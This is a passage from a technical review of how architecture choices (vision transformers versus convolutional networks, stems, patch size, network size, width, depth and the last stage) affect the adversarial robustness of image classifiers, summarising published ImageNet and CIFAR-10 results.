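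Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) instead adversarially trained both families on ImageNet, with similar training schemes and model sizes. Singh and colleagues report that Bai's team concluded the two were about equally robust. AutoAttack results for two of the Bai team's models support this. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters has 35.54% robust accuracy and a ViT-S with 22 million has 36.56%. With 5,000 test images, the 95% interval for such a difference is about ±1.9 points, so the 1.02-point gap could easily be due to chance.

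Under attacks that their training did not include, the same ViT is much more accurate than the same ResNet. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the ViT's accuracy is 41.40% and the ResNet's is 18.16%. At a budget of 75 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the accuracies are 21.82% and 3.90%. Equal training removed the transformer's advantage only against the kind of attack used in training.

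### Twenty architectures with one training recipe

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found the same split in a much wider comparison. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Every model was trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the same optimiser, batch size and data augmentation. They then attacked each model in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. They counted an image towards a model's worst-case accuracy only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

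| Network | Family | Clean | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) | Worst case over three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet | convolutional | 87.96% | 45.81% | 15.11% |
| ResNet | convolutional | 87.92% | 45.40% | 14.32% |
| WideResNet | convolutional | 89.54% | 44.13% | 20.88% |
| VGG | convolutional | 84.30% | 41.66% | 25.32% |
| CoAtNet | hybrid | 77.73% | 39.85% | 32.17% |
| PVTv2, 4-pixel patches | transformer | 75.99% | 38.18% | 33.54% |
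| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | transformer | 87.50% | 46.58% | 21.10% |
| ViT, 4-pixel patches | transformer | 78.76% | 38.00% | 29.24% |
| CvT | hybrid | 73.76% | 33.67% | 8.76% |

Based on this table, a designer who is confident that attackers will stay within the ℓ∞ budget would choose a residual network. A designer who expects other kinds of change might choose PVTv2 with 4-pixel patches and accept 12 points less clean accuracy. However, the worst-case column depends heavily on the budgets. The ℓ2 budget was 1.5, three times the one RobustBench uses, and the convolutional networks would presumably lose less accuracy with a smaller budget.

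The models also range from under 1 million to 56 million parameters. Liu and colleagues wrote that simply matching the sizes would make training collapse, so they compared a few pairs that were already similar in size. At a little over 9 million parameters each, ViT scores 29.24% in the worst case and ResNeXt, a convolutional network, scores 12.18%, but under AutoAttack ViT scores 38.00% and ResNeXt 42.66%. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why the two measures rank the models differently.

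CoAtNet's advantage over the ResNet may have little to do with attention, though. CoAtNet has four stages, and the designer can build each of the last three from either attention or convolution. With attention in all three, its worst-case accuracy was 30.30%. With convolution throughout, it was 27.64%, almost twice that of the ResNet. Attention in only one stage gave 26.69%, slightly less than with no attention.

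Patch size had a larger effect. Shrinking PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels to 1 raised its AutoAttack score above that of every network in the original comparison, but lowered its worst-case accuracy by more than 12 points. The transformer then had much the same strengths and weaknesses as a residual network. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer work more locally, so that it fits the texture of the attacks it trains on and resists other attacks less well. Small patches also require more computing, because halving the side of a patch gives four times as many tokens, and standard attention then makes sixteen times as many comparisons.

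Liu and colleagues mainly attribute the transformers' worst-case advantage to sparser weights in attention layers, meaning that more of the weights are close to zero. They derive an upper bound on a classifier's error under attack. If the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited, this bound no longer depends explicitly on the number of input values. The measurements fit this explanation only loosely, and sparsity is probably a small part of the answer at most. CvT's weights are sparser than VGG's, yet CvT has the lowest worst-case accuracy of all 20 networks. Pushing a ResNet towards sparse weights during training raised its worst-case accuracy by only about 2 points.

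### The stem

Singh and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of attention. They compared a ViT with an isotropic ConvNeXt, which also cuts the image into 16×16 patches and passes the tokens through a series of identical blocks, but uses convolutions in those blocks instead of attention. They also tested the standard ConvNeXt, a modernised residual network that starts from 4×4 patches and reduces the resolution in stages.

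Each network was tested with two stems. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a token in one step. A convolutional stem reaches the same number of tokens gradually, through layers of overlapping 3×3 filters that each halve the width and height. The ViT needs four such layers to match its 16-pixel-wide patches (2⁴ = 16), and the standard ConvNeXt needs two. Each layer also has a normalisation step and a smooth activation function. The convolutional stem enlarges the ViT only slightly, from 22.1 to 22.8 million parameters and from 4.6 to 5.0 billion operations per image, and the ConvNeXt hardly grows at all.

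All six models below started with weights from standard ImageNet training and then went through 300 epochs of adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Their robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at the same budgets used for Bai and colleagues' models.

| Network | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | patch | 69.22% | 44.04% | 37.52% | 15.12% |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 72.56% | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
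| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patch | 69.04% | 44.22% | 36.64% | 14.88% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 70.02% | 45.90% | 49.24% | 27.84% |
| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |

With patch stems, the ViT and the isotropic ConvNeXt are within a point of each other in every column, so replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference. With convolutional stems, the ViT leads by about 2 points in the ℓ∞ norm, roughly the width of the sampling interval. The convolutional stem raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms for all three networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, it added 4 points for the ViT but less than 1 for the standard ConvNeXt, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

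The models with convolutional stems had 100 extra epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training, because no pretrained versions existed. The extra training is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since changing the ConvNeXt's stem still raised its ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% when Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from random weights. They call the reason for the improvement on unseen norms an open question.

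The convolutional stem has a smaller effect in larger models. In ViT-B (87 million parameters), it added 2.6 points in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.2 in the ℓ2 norm, but lost 1.9 in the ℓ1 norm. In ConvNeXt-B, it added nothing measurable in the ℓ∞ norm and about 1 point in each of the other two. There is good reason to use a convolutional stem in a small model, but the choice matters much less in a large one.

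### Why random noise gives a different answer

The stem also affects how well a model handles random noise, but the best stem for noise can be the opposite of the best one for evasion attacks. Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 publicly available pretrained models on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. They recommend larger stem filters, such as 32-pixel rather than 16-pixel patches, and smaller input images.

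A large filter helps because random noise partly cancels when averaged over many pixels, which is also why such noise is weaker than an attack. Averaging k × k pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by k, but an ℓ∞ attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the same direction still shifts the average by the full ε.

Adversarially trained models show no benefit from large patches under attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained ViT-B with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Under twenty-step PGD at that budget, accuracy was 36.44% with the smaller patches and 27.51% with the larger ones. Larger images did not help a ViT-B tested by Kim and colleagues either. Its accuracy under noise was 60.91% at 224×224 pixels and 54.91% in the version for 384×384. But when Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images for a ConvNeXt-B from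 224×224 to 256×256, its AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

Even for noise, the rankings overstate the case for large patches. One ViT-B with 32-pixel patches rose from 1,075th place on clean images to 569th on noisy ones, but its accuracy under noise was only 58.44%. The corresponding 16-pixel model, which was also more accurate on clean images, reached 62.21% under noise. Testing a model on noisy images therefore doesn't replace testing it under attack.

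### Pretrained networks on small datasets

Many designers have only a few thousand labelled images, so they adapt a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained backbones, two losses and three fine-tuning methods on six small datasets, for 1,440 configurations in all. The study trained each model against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, then tested it on clean images, on common corruptions, and under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. It tuned the training settings separately for each configuration, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

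When the whole network was trained for 50 epochs, the best backbone was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that had ordinary supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k set and used the TRADES loss. Its accuracy averaged 66% across all datasets and tests. CoAtNet-2, a hybrid, came second and third with two kinds of pretraining, at about 63%. A convolutional network also came first on each of the six datasets.

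This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, since three of the five tests involve attacks or corruptions that were absent from training. Pretraining may explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues trained every network from scratch. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary pretraining raised the ℓ2 accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem from 28.9% to 42.4%, while a ViT-S went from 35.5% to 34.5%. The convolutional network's weakness on unseen norms may therefore come partly from training from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that convolutional and hybrid networks gained on average from the TRADES loss, whereas transformers did about equally well with ordinary adversarial training.

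Among networks of 5 to 10 million parameters, the guide recommends hybrids. The best was CoaT-tiny, which ranked 18th of 80 configurations with an average accuracy of 53%, ahead of many larger networks. EdgeNeXt-small came next. The guide lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional but discusses it as a hybrid, so the advantage of hybrids depends partly on how EdgeNeXt is classified. Only one pure transformer, DeiT-tiny, competed at this size.

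Two features of the study limit its use for other projects. It gave each backbone the same computing budget for tuning, so slower backbones got fewer attempts at finding good settings. It also tested no backbone larger than 90 million parameters, and transformers may do better at larger scales, according to the study. With only five epochs of training, or with only the final layer trained, backbones with adversarial pretraining took the top three places. Someone with little computing power should probably look for an adversarially pretrained backbone before considering whether it is convolutional, transformer or hybrid.

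*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that adversarially trained ViTs rely more on global than on local relations between patches in their early layers. It suggests that hybrid designs, which add the local processing of convolutional networks, may not suit these ViTs. The results for CoAtNet and the convolutional stem suggest the opposite, at least for those combinations. A stem does its local processing before the first attention layer, which may let the attention layers process global relations.

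### ViT-L/2 and the effect of training data

On CIFAR-10, WideResNets topped the robustness rankings for years, and the usual view was that transformers needed more data than such a small dataset provides. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by adding 50 million synthetic images. Their largest model, ViT-L/2, has 302 million parameters and uses 2-pixel patches. By their own measurements, it reaches 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255, although their full results table gives the latter as 74.94%. Either AutoAttack figure is higher than the 73.71% that RobustBench lists for the best WideResNet.

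That model trained for 10,000 epochs, so its score combines the effect of the architecture with that of very long training. Wu and colleagues also report results after 2,000 epochs with the same synthetic data and batch size as an earlier WideResNet-70-16:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
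| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 94.75% | 72.17% |

ViT-L/2's lead of 1.48 points is just outside the sampling interval of about ±1.3. ViT-B/2's lead of 0.62 points is well inside it, so Wu and colleagues overstate it by calling it a clear advantage. They also seem to have chosen the TRADES weight and one other setting by comparing accuracy on the test images, which would slightly favour their models. The results better support the claim that ViT-B/2 matches a network with three times as many parameters while using 21.85 billion operations per image instead of 38.81 billion.

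The synthetic images were essential. Trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, ViT-B/2 had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under forty-step PGD. When 80% of its training images were synthetic, these rose to 94.17% and 73.52%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. The convolutional network was probably the better choice when data was limited, but the transformer caught up and may have overtaken it when given plenty. Wu and colleagues observe that transformer-based models also lead RobustBench's table for ImageNet, where real training images are plentiful.

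### How much of a ranking comes from the training recipe

Training every network with the same recipe can also make a comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues found that ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, but 94.35% with Lion. A WideResNet-28-10 had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack with either optimiser, at 67.31% and 67.42%, though it needed a lower learning rate with Lion.

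Robustness also varies within a single architecture. Singh and colleagues list ViT-S models from four research groups, all with patch stems, whose AutoAttack accuracies on ImageNet range from 36.56% to 44.04%. In their own experiments, ordinary pretraining, heavy data augmentation and longer training together raised the accuracy of ViT-S by 12.2 points and ConvNeXt-T by 11.5. The order of these steps matters, because heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt once it had pretrained weights, but training failed when they used it from a random start.

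The two families differ much less when each is trained with a recipe that suits it. At about 88 million parameters, with convolutional stems and 250 epochs of adversarial training, ConvNeXt-B reaches 56.14% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and ViT-B reaches 54.66%. The ViT leads by 56.30% to 49.12% under ℓ2 attacks and by 32.06% to 23.34% under ℓ1 attacks. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither family is clearly better. They also list another group's ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B (a transformer that applies attention within small windows), both trained for 300 epochs against a three-step attack. Their accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks differ by only 0.34 points.

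For a known ℓ∞ threat, a designer gains little by switching between architecture families and can reasonably start from whichever network has a tested training recipe and suitable pretrained weights. Transformers are easier to justify when the attacker may use other norms, but the designer needs to check that this advantage holds for the particular starting weights. Large differences in network size complicate all these comparisons, as the next section discusses.

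### Whether an unusual architecture blocks transferred attacks

A designer might also choose a less common family in the hope that adversarial examples built on ordinary networks won't fool it. Awad and colleagues tested transfer between families on ImageNet. They built examples on four small networks (three convolutional and one ViT) and tried them on eight larger ones (seven convolutional and one ViT). Every network had an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one. The attack was a variant of PGD, designed to transfer well, that follows gradients averaged over versions of the image ranging from black to full brightness.

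When both the attacker's network and the target had adversarial training, the target's accuracy under attack averaged 13.16%. The average was 9.02% when both were convolutional networks and 11.95% when both were ViTs. Given the number of pairs of each kind, the average for networks from different families works out to about 22%. Attacks made on a network from a different family were therefore somewhat less effective, but the targets' clean accuracies were between about 59% and 69%, so most of the attacks still succeeded.

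How the attacker's network was trained mattered more. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy on average against examples built on ordinary networks, but only 13.16% against examples built on adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues think adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, so a change that disrupts those parts for one network also disrupts them for another.

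The experiment used a budget of 16/255, eight times the training budget. Even at 5/255, none of the study's 36 adversarially trained networks kept more than 13% accuracy under a direct PGD attack, so these figures may exaggerate how well attacks transfer at the budgets a designer normally plans for. Awad and colleagues leave rarer designs to future work, including networks based on Mamba, a state-space model that reads the patches in sequence while updating a running summary. None of the architecture comparisons above includes a Mamba-based network either. A designer relying on an unusual architecture would have to test it with examples built on adversarially trained networks from both main families, since an attacker can download those networks too.

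## Choosing the size and shape of the network

The most robust networks on RobustBench are also among the largest, and researchers have long suspected that size helps make them robust. Mądry and colleagues gave an intuitive reason. A robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere within ε of each training image, which takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images alone. A designer needs to know how much robustness extra parameters bring, and where in the network to put them.

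### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting n noisy data points *smoothly* takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. Fitting them without requiring smoothness usually takes about n. A smooth function here is one with a small Lipschitz constant, so a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output.

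Take a family of functions with p parameters, and labels that contain random noise with variance σ². With high probability over the data, every function f in the family whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a margin η satisfies

Lip(f) ≳ (η/σ) · √(nd/p),

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If p is about n, the Lipschitz constant must grow like √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The bound stops growing with d only when p reaches about nd.

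The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before anyone sees the data, and labels that are each −1 or 1 at random. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that for any function with Lipschitz constant L,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. In high dimensions, such a function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. It therefore can't be near −1 on a large share of them and near 1 on another large share, and at least one of these events has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting n independent points, with both labels well represented, has a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a family of N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times that. A family with p parameters behaves like a finite one in which log N is about p, so a fit is likely only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives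 the law.

The bound is close to the best possible. A sum of smooth bumps, one around each training point and scaled by that point's label, fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant if the points are far enough apart. This function needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the d coordinates and the label of each of the n points.

Later work tests how far the theorem depends on its assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs and obtains only Lip(f) ≳ √(n/p), so for some data about n parameters may be enough for a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke also had to limit the size of the weights, because three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds without this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer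 networks with piecewise linear activation functions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs that concentrate less tightly, functions with several outputs and data points that depend on one another. The original law concerns squared error, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a counterpart for classifiers. With fewer than about nd parameters, a classifier that fits its training data must have either a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence in its predictions.

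### What the law leaves open

Meeting the law's condition is necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. Peter cites a study by Bombari and colleagues of models in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier weights stay random. By the study's measure of sensitivity, these models were not robust, however many parameters they had.

The law also concerns training error and ℓ2 changes, whereas designers mostly measure test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. It applies only to functions whose training error is below the level of the label noise, so it need not apply if a developer stops training earlier. This matters when n is large. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. With 50 million synthetic images it would be about 154 billion, yet a WideResNet-70-16 with only 267 million parameters is much more robust with the synthetic images than without them.

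Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they called highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed if MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions rather than all 784. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

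The ImageNet estimate depends almost entirely on d, the effective dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that d was about a hundred times smaller than the number of input values, but they also cited a measurement of about 40. For their figure of 14 million images, d = 40 would give 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. They warned that such measurements may not suit the theorem, since data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The law is a good reason to expect larger networks to help, but a designer can't use it to calculate a size.

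### Networks of different sizes with the same training

RobustBench lists several networks of different sizes from the same study. The table shows their best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The parameter count for WideResNet-106-16 is extrapolated from similar networks.

| Network | Parameters | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
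| PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | about 415 million | 64.58% | not listed |

Between the two smallest networks, each doubling of the parameter count added 2.4 to 2.9 points of accuracy under attack. Between WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16, each doubling added only about 1 point, and the operations per image increased more than sevenfold over that step. The step to the largest network added 0.38 points, too little to distinguish from chance on 10,000 test images. With 1 million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose from 83.53% for the smallest network to 88.54% for WideResNet-70-16, then stayed level.

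Size helps less when training data is limited. In a study that used only CIFAR-10's own images, WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82% robust accuracy and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%. The PreActResNet-18 in the table, trained with 100 million synthetic images, beat both on robust and clean accuracy. The training recipes differed in other ways too, but a designer with a small network should probably look for more data before trying a bigger network.

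A larger set of experiments supports this. For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and training length. Without synthetic images, accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on whether they averaged the weights over the course of training. With 1 million synthetic images, the loss and weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more.

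Larger transformers show similarly small gains on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists three sizes of the XCiT transformer from one study, with robust accuracies of 56.14% (small), 57.27% (medium) and 57.58% (large). ViT-L/2, discussed in the previous section, beat ViT-B/2 by 0.86 points with 3.5 times as many parameters.

On ImageNet, the returns seem to diminish later. In Singh and colleagues' results, ViT-S with a convolutional stem has 22.8 million parameters and reaches 48.08% robust accuracy, while ViT-B has almost four times as many parameters and reaches 54.66%. That is a gain of more than 3 points per doubling of parameters, even though ViT-B had slightly less adversarial training. Robust ImageNet networks of this size may be too small for the task, as Bubeck and Sellke suspected.

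*A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that when pretrained networks were adapted to a small dataset, those with 80 to 90 million parameters clearly outperformed smaller ones, although a few small hybrids came close. Increasing the size from 25–30 million to 80–90 million parameters raised the average score by 43% after ordinary supervised pretraining, but by only 12% after adversarial pretraining, because the adversarially pretrained networks were already good at the smaller size. The advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training also grew with size. However, TRADES has to keep two passes through the network in memory, and according to the guide, developers of large robust systems currently prefer ordinary adversarial training.

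### Dividing a training budget between parameters and images

A larger network makes every training image more expensive to process, so at a fixed budget it gets fewer images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out the best compromise for CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

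L(N, D) = A/N^s + B/D^t + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, E, s and t are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations, compared with about 6·N·D for a language model. In Debenedetti and colleagues' figures for WideResNet-28-10, one pass through the network takes 10.5 billion operations, or about 290 per parameter, because a convolution reuses each weight at many positions in the image. The backward pass needed for learning roughly triples this, and the ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Multiplying these factors (290 × 3 × 9) gives the coefficient of about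 7,800.

For a fixed number of operations C, the loss is lowest where s·A/N^s = t·B/D^t, so the best network size N grows in proportion to C^(t/(s+t)) and the best amount of data D in proportion to C^(s/(s+t)). For good synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues found exponents of 0.48 for N and 0.52 for D, so a designer with four times the computing budget should roughly double both. For images from their worst generator, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27. When images are poor, adding more of them helps little, so more of the budget should go to the network.

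By these estimates, an earlier WideResNet-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and reached 71.59%. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% for the smaller network and 93.25% for the larger. The gain of 0.9 points in robust accuracy is within the sampling interval of about ±1.3, and the smaller network also trained on more distinct images from a better generator. Even so, the result is good evidence that a network less than a third the size can match the larger one. Among their own models at this budget, accuracy under AutoAttack also fell as size increased.

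A WideResNet-94-16 trained with a larger budget, on 500 million images counting repeats, reached 73.71%. Halving a network from the best size increases the training needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%, which is often worthwhile because a smaller network takes less computing to run.

Debenedetti and colleagues were much more pessimistic about the benefit of more computing power. They took the best accuracy against AutoAttack at each level of computation and found that it grew in proportion to the number of operations raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, raising 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to the computation.

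The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they spent the extra computation differently. Debenedetti and colleagues spent it on larger networks, more attack steps and more passes through at most 1 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the supply of new images along with the size of the network. Debenedetti's team trained a WideResNet-70-16 to 59.92%. If their power law held that far, reaching 73.71% would take about a billion times as much computation. The WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.71% used only about 35 times as much, by the 7,822·N·D formula. The exponent of 0.01 therefore describes the return on one way of spending computation, and a designer who can generate good new images should expect a better return.

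The 59.92% figure is also a reason to be cautious about published scores. Debenedetti and colleagues got it when they tried to reproduce a model with a reported accuracy of 63.58%. They checked their code and settings against the original but still fell more than 3.6 points short, a larger difference than the gain from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 in either column of the table above. They ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the shortfall was due to chance.

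### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and endless synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, three of them and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the WideResNet-94-16 had misclassified. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, and did about 25 percentage points better on the original versions of the same images. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

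The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

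The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. One is an extrapolation to about a billion times more computation than the largest training run. The other comes from three people who knew the study's purpose and looked at images made to fool one particular network. Attacking a different network would produce different images, perhaps with more or fewer invalid ones. The finding that some test images are invalid is much more secure, and it means a perfect score at 8/255 isn't a sensible target. But invalid images don't explain most of the remaining errors, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still recognisable by the team's rule.

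### Width, depth and the strength of the robust loss

A WideResNet's parameter count grows roughly in proportion to its depth but with the square of its width, because a layer twice as wide has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula fits networks of quite different shapes using only the total parameter count, which suggests that the total matters more than the shape within the range they studied. But the best training settings can depend on width.

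Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which no change within the attack budget alters the prediction. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) also measured perturbation stability, the share of images for which no such change alters the prediction, whether or not it is correct. They trained 34-layer WideResNets of widths 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. At the usual weight β = 6, clean accuracy rose with width from 76.26% to 84.90%, but stability fell from 69.33% to 67.25%. Raising β made the predictions more stable, and the best β was higher for wider networks. The table gives averages over three runs, with robust accuracy measured under twenty-step PGD.

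| Width | Robust, β = 6 | Best β | Robust, best β | Clean, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% | 73.78% |
| 5 | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% | 81.59% |
| 10 | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% | 82.21% |

Doubling the width from 5 to 10 adds 0.82 points when each network is trained with a suitable β, though it requires about four times as many parameters. Testing only β = 6 would show no benefit, so identical training settings again make the comparison unfair. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 for every size, so their results may understate what the largest networks can do.

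Tuning β separately for a wide network takes a lot of computing. Wu and colleagues instead tuned it on a very narrow network and recorded the ratio between the error on clean images and the penalty for unstable predictions, the two parts of the loss. While training a wider network, they continuously adjusted β to keep that ratio. For width 10, this took 50 GPU hours instead of 192 and gave accuracy within 0.03 points of separate tuning. The resulting network scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model of the same shape, so gradient masking doesn't explain the improvement.

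They also offered a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. For a fully connected network of width m and depth H whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they bounded the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by a multiple of √(mH). This is only an upper limit, but their measurements during training also showed steeper gradients in wider networks. The result is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's proof that a small network can't fit noisy data smoothly. A smooth fit is possible in a larger network, but training with too small a β may not find it.

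Theory gives less guidance on depth. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. They found that when weights change little in training, widening the network at first makes its output more sensitive to small input changes, then less. The effect of depth depends on the size of the random starting weights. With LeCun initialisation, their bound on sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about 0.71 with each added layer. With He initialisation, which uses weights √2 times as large, that factor disappears and the bound grows with depth.

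Zhu and colleagues measured the average effect of random changes, which are much weaker than an attack, so their results aren't a good basis for choosing an initialisation. Part of the apparent benefit of depth may also come from smaller outputs, and shrinking all of a network's scores equally doesn't change its decisions. Depth alone seems to add little once a network is deep. Going from WideResNet-70-16 to WideResNet-106-16 changed only the depth, and the gain of 0.38 points could be chance.

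### Shrinking the last stage

A designer can also move parameters from one part of a network to another. A WideResNet has three stages, and each stage after the first has a lower resolution and twice as many channels as the one before. Doubling the channels quadruples the weights in a layer, so the last stage holds about three quarters of all the parameters.

Much of that last stage seems unnecessary for robustness, or even harmful to it. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes experiments that varied the depth and width of each stage of a WideResNet-34-10, with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Narrowing either of the first two stages generally reduced robustness, while narrowing the last one could improve it. Making the last stage shallower had a similar effect, but narrowing it saved more parameters for the same improvement. A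 network with widths of 10, 10 and 4 had 17.05 million parameters, compared with 22.19 million for one with nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and about 46 million for the original. With too few filters in the last stage, though, the network may no longer learn properly.

RobustBench lists a network from this study, WideResNet-34-R, at 61.56%, or 62.54% with averaged weights. Ordinary WideResNets with 28 or 34 layers and extra real training data reach between about 55% and 63%, depending on the training method. We therefore can't confirm from the leaderboard that a smaller last stage helps, and the case for it depends on experiments that kept the training the same.

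*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern for networks based on ResNet-50, whose four stages have three, four, six and three blocks. The networks were more robust when depth increased from stage to stage, except for a much shallower last stage. Four stages gave the highest clean and robust accuracy with far fewer operations than three, while networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust. The study also tuned three settings that control width within a stage, but combining the best value of each made the network less robust. Changes that help separately therefore need to be tested together.

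## Choosing activation functions, normalisation and block layout

Once a designer has settled a network's size and shape, most of the remaining choices concern its blocks, the small groups of layers that the network repeats. A block in a residual network applies a few convolutions, normalises their outputs, passes them through an activation function and adds the result to the block's input. Changes to these parts have raised robust accuracy by several percentage points on ImageNet, but they add almost nothing on CIFAR-10 when the network is large and has plenty of training data.

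### Why a smooth activation function can help

ReLU, the usual activation function, has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its gradient can jump when an input near zero changes slightly. This is a bigger problem for adversarial training than for ordinary training, because adversarial training uses gradients both to build the adversarial examples and to update the parameters.

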